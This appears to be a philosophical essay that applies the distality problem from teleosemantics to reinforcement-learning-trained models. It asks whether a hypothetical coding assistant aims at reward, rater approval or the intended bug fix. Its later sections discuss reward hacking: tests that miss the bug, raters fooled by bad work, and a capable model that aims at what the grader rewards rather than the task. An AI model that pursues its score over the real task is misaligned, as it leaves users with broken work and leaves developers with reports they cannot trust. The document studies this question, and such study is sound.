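# Does a trained model aim at reward, rater approval or the intended task? The distal-content problem in reinforcement learning

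## How reward trains a model, and how history is said to fix meaning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm then changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Companies use it to turn large language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants that answer questions and write software. Each score comes at the end of a short chain of events. A developer wants something done, the system's output does it or fails to, and a person or a program judges the output and assigns the score. Philosophers who study representation have long disputed what makes an inner state about one link in a causal chain rather than another, and many of them look for the answer in the history that produced the state. The same question arises about which link, if any, a trained model's behaviour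 is aimed at.

### Policy, episode and reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that maps a reading to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action. An episode is one complete run of these steps. At first the policy is random and the temperature fluctuates. After many episodes the thermostat learns a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70.

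With a language model, the policy is the network. The prompt replaces the temperature reading, and the whole response usually counts as one action, so a prompt and its response make a complete episode with a single reward at the end. Unlike the thermostat, which starts with no training, a language model has already learned to predict huge amounts of text before reward training begins. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from that starting point.

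The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions of them. A training algorithm has to work out how to change them. The standard method is the policy gradient, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives in its simplest form for language models:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

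Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the model earns with them. The model $\pi_\theta$ gives response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward for that response. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and responses, and $\nabla_\theta$ means a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. So $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and $R(x,y)$ scales it. The algorithm samples some responses, averages these scaled gradients and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

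The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the average reward. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$ over all possible responses. Only the probability depends on the weights, so only the probability needs differentiating. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum back into an average over the model's own responses. Computing the update therefore doesn't require differentiating the reward or knowing how it was produced. The reward enters only as a number, so two graders that give the same numbers to the same responses produce the same update, even if their reasons differ.

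Updates based on raw rewards are noisy, so most versions subtract a baseline, ideally the reward the model can expect on that prompt. Suppose the model succeeds on a prompt a quarter of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a baseline of 0.25, a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25, so the failure becomes less probable. Without a baseline, a failure contributes nothing, and each success changes the weights just as training the model to imitate a worked example would. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likens the update with pass-or-fail rewards to supervised learning, which is ordinary training on correct answers, except that here the model wrote the answers.

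### Where the number comes from

Whatever produces the reward is the grader. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a tactful email, the usual grader is a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model $r$ gives every response a score, and its training assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

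$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. The reward model then scores responses that no person has read. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose methods went into ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The reward model is a proxy for the raters' judgments, which are themselves a proxy for what the developer wanted.

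When a program can check an answer, it can grade it directly, by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. Lambert and his colleagues named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, in their work on the Tülu 3 models, and it became famous with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The last stage of R1's training used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

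The running example is a coding assistant with a mixed grader. Its prompt is a report of a bug that makes an online shop charge customers twice if they reload the payment page. The assistant opens files, edits them, runs commands and submits a patch with a note explaining it. A test suite then awards 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. A reward model, trained on programmers' comparisons of earlier patches and notes, adds a smaller amount for quality. The intended task is to stop the shop from charging customers twice. The policy gradient carries over with little change, with $y$ now standing for everything the assistant writes during the session. The computer's replies add no terms of their own to the gradient because the weights don't affect how the computer responds to a given command.

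### What it is for a state to be about something

The content of a mental state is what the state is about or directed at. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). We can identify a state's content by asking what would make it correct or satisfied. The thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false otherwise (Papineau 2016, *Teleosemantics*). A desire for chocolate is satisfied if whoever has it gets chocolate.

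Some states must have content that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them. Papineau grants that interpretation is a fair start on explaining why sentences have content. But interpreting a sentence means connecting it with a thought, and the thought has content too. If a further thought had to interpret that one, the explanation would never end. Similarly, if we explain a trained model's aim by citing what its developers had in mind, we describe their intentions but leave open whether the model's behaviour is aimed at the same thing.

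Any theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. If someone sees a crumpled piece of paper blow down the street and takes it for a cat, their mental state is about a cat but the object is paper, so they have misrepresented it. A theory that cannot describe the episode this way cannot distinguish getting things right from getting them wrong, and it loses most of the reason for talking about content.

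The crude causal theory cannot explain this mistake. It holds that states of type R are about things of type C if and only if Cs cause Rs, which sounds reasonable for perception, since cats do cause people to think of cats. But here crumpled paper caused the cat-state, so the theory has to count paper among the things the state represents. The state's content becomes something like "cat or crumpled paper", and the viewer was right after all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in the 1980s. It applies to every apparent error, because whatever causes the state becomes part of what the state correctly represents. The theory also gives the wrong content in cases that involve no error. Talk of a friend's childhood dog may remind someone of a childhood cat, and the theory then has to count talk of dogs as part of what the cat-thought is about.

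It must also be possible to fail at an aim. If an assistant's behaviour were aimed at whatever it brings about, an assistant whose patch took down the whole payment page would have been aiming to do that, and no assistant could ever fail. Both cases call for a standard that a state or a piece of behaviour can fall short of.

### Functions that come from history

Biology appears to supply a standard for judging when something has failed. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is historical. Ancestral hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by moving blood, not by making noise, and that is why hearts exist now. On this selected-effect theory, a thing's function is what things of its type were selected for doing. A heart that has stopped therefore still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors can call it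 a failing heart and why the theory interests people who want to explain error. The standard is descriptive and does not imply that hearts have duties.

In Larry Wright's version from the 1970s, the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition counts too many things as functions. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) repeats a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. Poisoning repairmen meets both conditions, but it is hardly the leak's function. Later writers therefore also require a proper process of selection, and some count only recent selection, so on their view a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight.

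A trait can also have a function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what they are for. Papineau makes the same point with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that most eagle calls are false alarms set off by clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because it helped the monkeys survive on the few occasions when there was an eagle and they looked up in time.

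Theories that derive content from functions in this way are called teleosemantics. According to Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, their strength is explaining error and unreliable representation, and their controversial consequence is that an organism's past affects what its present thoughts are about. For example, an exact replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would have no selection history and so, on a strict reading, no thoughts about anything. Most of the work concerns belief-like states, with less on desire-like ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. This is a limitation here, because a model's aims are desire-like.

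Papineau takes the terms "producer" and "consumer" from Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics. The producer is the mechanism that makes a representation, and the consumer is the mechanism that uses it to do its own job. In the vervet example, the monkey that gives the call is the producer, and the monkeys that look up in response are the consumers. Both can be inside one animal, as when the visual system produces a state and the system that controls movement consumes it. The terms also extend naturally to a network, though Papineau does not apply them to one. Some layers of the coding assistant might produce a state when reading the payment code, and later layers might consume it when writing the patch.

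Several teleosemantic writers hold that learning can confer functions, as evolution does, and Butlin applies the idea to machines. In his comparison, which he calls imperfect, the trained system corresponds to the population. Its combinations of weights persist or change the way traits spread or die out, and feedback plays the role of differential reproduction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more cautious about whether large models undergo the right kind of selection, but adds that on some prominent theories learning can confer functions without selection.

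Assume that training resembles natural selection closely enough for these theories to apply to a trained model. The main difference is that mutations are random, while each change to a model's weights is directed towards a better score. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider this difference irrelevant because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

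However, a system can have a function without having goals, as a heart does. Butlin reserves goals for systems whose learning is sensitive to how an output changes the next input and so the rewards available later. This excludes image classifiers and, generally, programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, since nothing such a program does alters its situation. Lambert remarks that training on single responses has this slot-machine structure when the whole response is treated as one action. By Butlin's test, the coding assistant has a better claim to a goal than a chatbot scored on one reply, because the assistant's edits change what it finds when it next runs the program. The distinction is not sharp, because a chatbot's own earlier words are also part of its input as it writes.

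A selection history has to favour a thing because of some property, and it can be hard to say which property that is. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) contrasts two stages of training. On this account, learning to predict text favours outputs because they are statistically probable, and sensible answers are a fortunate by-product, whereas fine-tuning weeds out inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. That may be right, but an inappropriate answer affects the weights only through somebody's disapproval and a low score, so one could equally say that fine-tuning weeds out answers because they were disapproved of or because they scored low.

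In one successful episode, the coding assistant stopped the shop from charging anyone twice, so the tests passed. Its patch and note were of the sort programmers prefer, so the reward model gave a high score. The resulting reward was high, and training adjusted the weights. Thousands of such episodes shaped the assistant's behaviour. We could separate the heart's pumping from its thumping by their history because the thumping had contributed nothing. In the assistant's history, the finished task, the approval and the reward all contributed, usually together, and each is a plausible answer to what its behaviour was selected for. Philosophers call the general difficulty the distality problem, and have debated it mostly by asking whether a frog's prey signal is about the fly or about something nearer the frog's eye. A model's target is whatever its behaviour is aimed at. Is the assistant's target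 the reward, the approval of raters or the intended task, and what would make one of these the right answer?

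## What the frog's signal means

The frog in this debate comes from a neurophysiology paper by Lettvin and colleagues, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). The paper reports that a frog takes little or no notice of the stationary parts of its surroundings and will starve to death amid food that doesn't move. It chooses its food only by size and movement. Some of the nerve fibres from its eye to its brain respond best when a small dark object enters the part of the visual field that the fibre covers, stops, and then moves intermittently. The response doesn't change when the lighting changes or when a picture of grass and flowers moves behind the object, and the moving picture alone produces no response. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

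Philosophers usually discuss a simplified frog. When a small, dark, moving thing crosses its view, some inner state occurs and the tongue shoots out. The visual system produces the state, and the mechanism for catching prey uses it. This gets the frog a fly often enough to explain why frogs have the mechanism. Philosophers have used the question of what the inner state is about to raise at least four different problems, and solving one can leave the others unsolved.

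### The fly or the image on its retina

Light reflected from the fly forms an image on the frog's retina and triggers signals in the optic nerve, which cause the inner state. The distality problem is to explain why the state is about the fly and not about the light, the image or the nerve signals, which are all closer to it in the causal chain. Human perception is plainly of distant objects. Someone who sees a chair across the room sees a solid object some distance away, not a pattern of firing in their retinas. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they would not try to walk over and sit on it.

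Selection history doesn't obviously favour the view that an animal's signal represents a distant object rather than the image on its retina. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses the toad to explain why. Worms reliably activate a cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2) cells. On the selected-effect theory, the toad's visual mechanism has the function of activating these cells in response to worms. But ancestral toads caught worms only by responding to worm-shaped impressions on their retinas, so the mechanism also has the function of activating the cells in response to those impressions.

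Treating a signal's most reliable correlate as its content makes the problem worse. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, points out that any representation correlates more reliably with the evidence a creature detects than with the thing that evidence indicates. Suppose we recognise cows only by a cowish look, mooing and the smell of manure. A horse in a good enough cow costume, with manure on it and a hidden loudspeaker playing moos, would fool all of us. If a representation were about its most reliable correlate, nobody would ever have thought about cows, only about cowish looks, sounds and smells.

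Buckner's main subject is a dispute about whether chimpanzees understand what other chimpanzees see. Sceptics suggest that a chimpanzee may register only the evidence for seeing, such as an unobstructed line from the other animal's eyes to a piece of food. They can take any hypothesis on which the animal represents a mental state and produce a rival that makes the same predictions, by replacing the mental state with the observable evidence for it. One of the sceptics designed an experiment meant to tell the two kinds of hypothesis apart, using fake orange bananas and a red screen that makes real bananas look orange. Buckner argues that it fails because the rival hypothesis can include the screen among the evidence. On this view, better experiments won't end the dispute until the researchers agree on what it takes for one thing to represent another.

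### Bacteria and a bar magnet

The philosopher Fred Dretske raised the problem with a much simpler organism. Some aquatic bacteria need to stay away from oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, in Scientific American, describes how the field lines slope, so that swimming along them takes the bacteria down towards the mud, which contains relatively little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it up into oxygen-rich water and die.

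This looks like a natural case of error, and it is one if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. They pointed the bacteria towards such sediment, and there was none in that direction. But suppose their function is to indicate local magnetic north, meaning the direction of the magnetic field wherever the bacteria happen to be. The bar magnet changed that direction, and the magnetosomes followed the change correctly. On this description nothing misrepresented anything, and the bacteria died of an accurate reading. (If the function is to indicate the Earth's own magnetic north there is a mistake again, but it is a mistake about the planet's field and not about oxygen.)

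The history supports both descriptions of the signal, as indicating the sediment and as indicating the magnetic field. Selection favoured bacteria whose magnets indicated the sediment, and the magnets did this by indicating the field. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error. Giving the bacteria a second detector would not help much. If they could also find the sediment by sensing dim light, someone could still say that their inner state indicates "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske's eventual answer relied on creatures that can keep learning new signs of the same thing.

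We could decide that bacteria don't represent anything, since even dead ones line up with a magnetic field, as a compass needle does. That would settle the case of the bacteria but not that of the chair across the room. The bacteria also differ from the frog because a fly causes the image on the frog's retina, whereas mud does not cause the Earth's magnetic field. The two merely go together where the bacteria live. This was enough for Dretske, whose notion of indicating requires only a dependable correlation, but without a causal link the bacteria are not a pure example of a choice between near and far links in one causal chain.

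### A fly, food or a small, dark, moving thing

If the frog's state is about the thing in front of it rather than its retina, we still have to say whether the state represents that thing as a fly, as food, or just as something small, dark and moving. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, contrasts these with a pellet from a BB gun. A pellet might well set off the frog's tongue, but the state doesn't mean "pellet", since catching pellets never benefited frogs.

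Which snaps are mistakes depends on which candidate meaning is right. In the table, the frog snaps at a small dark beetle it can eat, at a pellet, and at empty space when an experimenter projects a moving fly-shaped image straight into its eye.

| What the state means | Edible beetle | Pellet | Projected image, no object |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly-shaped image on the retina | Correct | Correct | Correct |
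| There is a small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| There is frog food | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| There is a fly | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The projected image is the only case that distinguishes the retinal reading from the reading that the state is about some small, dark, moving thing. The beetle and the pellet distinguish three views about what the frog takes an object in the world to be. Garson calls the first disagreement "horizontal" and the second "vertical". There is also a vertical disagreement about the toad. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the toad's T5(2) cells represent a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, while others say they represent a worm or an edible snack, but all of them are talking about the same wriggling animal.

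The popular frog-and-fly example mostly illustrates this choice among properties, although writers also use it to introduce the distality problem. When they argue over whether the frog's state means "fly" or "food", they already assume that the state is about something outside the frog.

Neander puts the candidate contents in order: the frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. Contents near the start of this series are "low" and those near the end are "high". Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's observation that low content makes the frog right more often, while high content makes being right more useful to it. Suppose a frog catches a hundred small, dark, moving things, of which seventy are edible. If its state means "small, dark, moving thing", the state is correct all hundred times, but the frog gets a meal only seventy of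 those times. If the state means "food", it is correct only seventy times, but the frog gets a meal each time it is correct. How often the state is correct and how often a correct state brings a meal are both relevant to why frogs with this mechanism survived, but neither shows which content is the true one. Millikan holds that the content is frog food, Neander that it is the visible features, and Nicholas Agar combines the two as "small, dark, moving frog food".

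### Properties that always occur together

Jerry Fodor used the frog to attack teleosemantics more generally. Suppose, unrealistically, that the flies in the frog's habitat were exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at flies then helped ancestral frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because these were the same snaps. We can describe the mechanism's function either way. But if the signal's content depends on which description we choose, then it comes from us and not from nature, and teleosemantics has failed to explain content in natural terms.

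In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor later made the point with flies and "ambient black nuisances". He accepts that being selected for catching flies differs from being selected for catching ambient black nuisances, even if the flies and the nuisances are the same insects. But he argues that selection can't respond to this difference, because any process that selects a mechanism for catching flies thereby selects one that catches the nuisances.

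The usual reply is that "selection for" is a causal notion. According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there was selection for a trait if the trait caused better survival and reproduction. Two properties can always occur together even though only one of them has this effect. The heart both pumps and thumps, for example, but only the pumping helps the animal survive. Biologists often have excellent evidence about which property was the cause. When a field pest becomes resistant to the insecticide DDT, they can say that there was selection for resistance, whatever else the surviving insects had in common. Shapiro, in *Darwin and Disjunction*, adds a reply from foraging theory, the study of how animals search for food. Its generalisations treat an animal's representation as the solution to a survival problem, and the representation looks like a solution only under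 certain descriptions.

Fodor had raised a harder case in 1996, before the objection grew into a general attack on the idea of "selection for". It involves two properties that can't occur separately, even in principle. Any closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, yet we can think about its sides without thinking about its angles, which raises the question of whether selection could ever distinguish those thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers by separating two cases. If two properties have different causal powers, they can play different parts in a history of selection, however regularly they occur together. If they have exactly the same causal powers, then on some reasonable views they are one property, and the two thoughts differ only in how they present it. That answer seems good enough, since most teleosemantic theories are meant to explain what a thought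 refers to, not every difference between thoughts.

The causal reply mostly works against Fodor, but it may not tell us what the frog's state means. *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction* (Goode and Griffiths, 1995) argues that it doesn't. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga) later argued that both Goode and Griffiths and the people they criticised misapplied Sober's idea. Whoever is right, the main difficulty is that the reply rules out only properties that played no causal role, and several of the candidates in the frog's case did play one.

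### When every step helped

In Neander's example, a gene in a population of antelopes altered the shape of their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so their blood took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture in summer. The better diet helped them resist disease, escape predators more vigorously and attract more mates, so they survived longer and left more offspring. We could say that the function of the altered haemoglobin is to carry more oxygen, but we could equally say that it is to get the antelopes to good pasture.

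Sober's test doesn't distinguish between these answers. The antelopes reached the pasture because they took up more oxygen, and they had more young because they reached the pasture. There was selection for every step because each one helped to spread the gene, unlike the heart's thumping, which is only a side effect.

The frog's mechanism has the same structure. Responding to small, dark, moving things helped the frog catch and eat them, which helped it survive and breed. Being small, dark and moving mattered because it allowed the frog to detect its prey, and being nutritious mattered because the prey then nourished the frog. This explanation doesn't depend on Fodor's unrealistic assumption. Even if half the small, dark, moving things in the pond were specks of mud, both properties would still have contributed to selection whenever the frog caught a meal.

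Desires raise the same problem. Papineau holds that a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a desire for food normally leads to bodily movements, then to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients and finally to greater biological fitness, and one could argue that selection favoured the desire for producing any of these. Most people who want food don't want greater biological fitness, so a theory has to explain why the desire's content is food rather than these later effects.

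### Potassium and the "far-out" problem

A theory can also place content too far from the creature. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that the distality problem is fundamental for theories that base perceptual content on what causes a perception, including Neander's. In one of his thought experiments, which Garson retells, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. Does the state in the toad's brain mean that there is a red speck or potassium-rich food?

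In Schulte's account, the potassium makes the insect red, the redness affects the light that reaches the toad's eye, and the light causes the brain state. The toad therefore responds to the potassium by responding to the redness, just as it responds to an insect by responding to an image on its retina. A rule that prefers the more distant cause, and so selects the insect over the retinal image, will for the same reason select the potassium over the redness. This is awkward for Neander, who wants perception to represent visible surface features and not hidden ones. Carolyn Price had already called this the "far-out" version of the distality problem.

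Garson thinks the dispute is misnamed. Everyone in it agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and they disagree only about whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. The dispute is therefore another choice among properties, which a solution to the distality problem need not settle.

Schulte's classification has some merit, because the potassium is an earlier cause in the same chain. With ordinary frog food, by contrast, a fly's nutritional value doesn't make it small, dark or mobile, and the frog's eye can't respond to it. The potassium case therefore belongs to the distality problem if that problem concerns near and far links in a causal chain, but not if it concerns which object a state is about. Still, Garson's division has a practical advantage. It would be odd to call a theory a failure if it explained very well how perception represents things beyond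 the retina but didn't also explain how much of an insect's chemistry a toad can perceive.

### The same problems in a trained model

Dretske, Fodor and Neander were writing about organisms, so applying their problems to trained models goes beyond what they claimed. Fodor's problem is probably the least troublesome. Suppose every patch that passed the tests during the coding assistant's training also happened to use short variable names. The updates would have made short names more common. But the tests didn't check names, so by Sober's standard the training selected for passing the tests and not for short names.

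The other three arise together. The mended payment page, the grader's verdict and the reward are successive links in a chain, so we can ask which link the assistant's behaviour is aimed at. We can also ask which property it is aimed at, since the same patch stops the double charge, passes the tests and looks to programmers like good work. And because every link helped to change the weights, as every step helped to spread the antelopes' gene, we can't use Sober's test to choose between them. The assistant's case differs from the frog's in the order of causes. The frog's signal is the last step in its chain, after the fly, the light and the image, whereas the candidates for the assistant's target are all effects of its behaviour.

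## From the finished task to the weight update: three candidate targets

When the coding assistant submits its patch for the double charge, a chain of events connects that patch to what the assistant will write in future. The intended task, approval and reward lie at different points on this chain.

| Link | In the online shop | Candidate target |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The assistant submits a patch and a note | |
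| State of the task | The payment page charges once on reloading, or still charges twice | Intended task |
| Evidence | The grader has a test log and the text of the patch and note | |
| Judgement | The tests pass or fail, and the reward model estimates what programmers would prefer | Approval |
| Recorded score | The training program stores a number | Reward |
| Weight update | The algorithm makes this output more or less probable | |
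| Influence after training | The changed weights shape patches for real customers | |

Only some of the evidence depends on the state of the task. A test that reloads the payment page produces a log that depends on whether the bug is gone, but the note to the reward model reads the same either way. Suppose the tests check only that the page loads and shows the right price. The patch still affects whether customers pay twice, but the score would have been the same if the bug had remained. The intended task is then a side effect, like the heart's thumping, and no longer a link in the chain. This can't happen to the frog's food, because a frog that catches nothing gets no meal.

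Approval is also hard to place in the chain. When a reward model does the grading, no rater reads the patch. The raters judged other patches earlier, and the reward model uses those judgements to predict how much they would approve of this one. (Raters can also approve of bad work that fools them, which is a separate difficulty.) The last link, the weight update, lies outside the episode, though the behavioural selection model, an account of which motives training favours, extends the chain to include it.

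### What the reward represents and what the policy aims at

We can ask what the reward signal represents or what the policy's goal is. The signal comes late in the causal chain, as the frog's inner state does, so to find what it represents we look back at its causes. The intended task is the remote cause, like the fly, and the rater's judgement is a nearer one. To find the policy's goal, we look forward from its output, where the mended page is the nearest of the three candidates and the reward is the furthest.

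A general preference for near or far links therefore gives different answers to the two questions. Someone who always prefers the more distant candidate will conclude that the reward represents the task but that the policy aims at reward. We can't apply a solution to the frog's problem to a trained model until we know which question the solution is meant to answer.

The answers are also independent of each other. A pass in a driving test represents competent driving, but the learner may only want the licence. In the assistant's case, the signal and the goal belong to different systems. The score goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the weights, and the model never has to receive it as input.

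The consequences of a learner's actions can shape it even if it doesn't represent them. Butlin describes Monte Carlo control, which records how much reward followed each action in each situation, averages the totals, and then makes the actions with higher averages more likely. The effects of the actions determine these totals, but the system doesn't need to represent which situations its actions lead to. Similarly, the finished task, the approval and the reward all helped to shape the assistant, but this doesn't establish that it represents any of them.

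### Reward as the good itself, or as evidence of it

Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually treat reward as the goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the subject of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. On this constitutive reading, the reward teaches the agent and is also what the agent seeks, rather than a stand-in for something else. If a fault in the scoring program gives a blank patch a 1, the blank patch counts as a success.

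Reinforcement learning also uses "goal" in a more ordinary way. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that writers in the field have long used the word for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. Fixing the payment page is a goal in this sense, and a blank patch doesn't achieve it.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that reward represents a preference over policies, a ranking of whole ways of behaving. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward changes nothing important because the ranking stays the same. But rewards of the usual kind depend only on the most recent situation, so they can't express some preferences. Suppose an assistant has to colour two buttons, and the developer will accept green or blue as long as they match.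 A reward based on one button at a time can't express this, because the reward for a green second button would have to be higher than for a blue one if the first button is green, and lower if the first is blue. The coding assistant's grader avoids this limit by scoring the whole session at once.

We can use this proposal to tell when two reward schemes are equivalent, but not whether a trained model aims at the finished task, approval or reward. If these three always occur together, ranking policies by any one of them gives the same order.

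The evidential reading, by contrast, treats reward as a sign of something else. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes it mainly for natural minds. Signals from food or injury are evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. Similarly, a signal from the retina updates our estimate of how far away a chair is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. On this reading, someone who could trigger their own reward signal by pressing a button would gain nothing from it, just as they would gain nothing from an optical illusion whose source they knew. The constitutive reading implies that pressing the button all day would be the best possible life, which de Font-Reaulx counts against it.

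In the formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in $s'$. The agent receives only an observation $o$. It can revise its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. But an ordinary learning algorithm that treats $o$ as its reward will also reach the right values, at least when it can keep a separate estimate for each situation, if

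$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,] = u_\theta(s,a,s').$$

The signal can be noisy, but it has to be right on average for each kind of event. The textbook set-up is the special case in which the signal is the value. If value lies in healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the condition fails and the algorithm doesn't reach the right values.

This result gives the evidential reading only limited support, because seeking the signal and seeking the value lead to the same behaviour when the signal is right on average. When the signal is biased, the ordinary algorithm still follows it and chooses the sugar. A learner that treats reward as evidence needs a separate estimate of value to correct the signal. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

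The policy gradient makes no such correction, because it multiplies by whatever number it receives. The coding assistant's developers can treat a score as evidence that the shop works, and discard it if they find a fault in the tests. So the evidential reading describes what the developers do with the reward better than what the algorithm does with it. (De Font-Reaulx doesn't apply it to a case like this one, but does argue that a rational evidentialist agent would not manufacture its own reward.)

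### The effect that selection favoured a desire for producing

A policy's goal is more like a desire than a perception. On Papineau's account, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, but selection favours a whole series of effects. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau accepts that a desire has this "concertina" of functions and uses an idea of Neander's to pick out the one whose failure would show that the desire itself was malfunctioning. Lungs, for example, have the function of getting oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles go short, the heart may be at fault. If the blood leaves the lungs without oxygen, the lungs are at fault, so oxygenating the blood is the function peculiar to them. The desire for sex likewise has the functions of producing sexual activity, conception and healthy children. A failure to conceive may be the fault of the reproductive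 organs, but Papineau argues that a lack of sexual activity shows that the desire has failed, so the desire is for sex and not for children.

Papineau does not apply this test to trained models, but we can try. Suppose the assistant has some state that works like a desire and leads it to make different edits for different bugs. If the test machine crashes and records a 0 for a good patch, or the reward model underrates the patch, that state has still done its job. If the shop still charges twice, something in the assistant has probably failed. So Papineau's test favours the intended task over approval and reward, which also depend on a working grader.

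This result holds only when the task is part of the causal chain that leads to the weight update. If the tests never detected double charging, preventing it wasn't why selection favoured the assistant's state. The nearest effect that selection did favour would be something like code that passes the tests.

Another problem is that the test can identify a desire's peculiar function only if we assume true beliefs and favorable circumstances. A person may want sex but not find a partner, or have a false belief about where to look for one, without any fault in the desire. Similarly, the assistant may fail to mend the page because it misread the code. But if we can assume that it reads the code correctly, it is unclear why we can't also assume that the grader works, which would make reward the peculiar function.

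Papineau would probably answer that the grader lies outside the system that contains the desire. The content then depends on where the system ends, as he accepts for the frog. The same signal represents flies for the prey-catching system, stomach-fillers for the larger system that swallows them, and nutrients for the digestive system. He thinks only a system of beliefs and desires avoids this dependence, because its desires set specific ends. A creature could meet this requirement with simple drives that combine with sensory states to trigger behaviour. The frog doesn't meet it because each channel of information from its eye controls only one kind of behaviour. In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, Papineau had already suggested that the frog's signal may have no definite meaning. A coding assistant that uses what it learns about a file for many different purposes looks more like a creature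 with beliefs than the frog does, but it is less clear whether it has anything like a desire.

Papineau also explains why evolution gave us desires for things nearer than reproductive success. Our ancestors usually couldn't work out what would maximise that success, so selection gave them easier goals that correlated with it, such as warmth, food and sex. In an earlier chapter, *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau imagines hyper-intelligent beings whose only aim is to pass on their genes. We can tell that we aren't like them because we keep eating chocolate when we know it only makes us fat. Papineau's explanation of our nearer goals may apply less well to a capable model. If working out what a grader rewards is easier than doing the task, there is less reason for training to favour the nearer goal.

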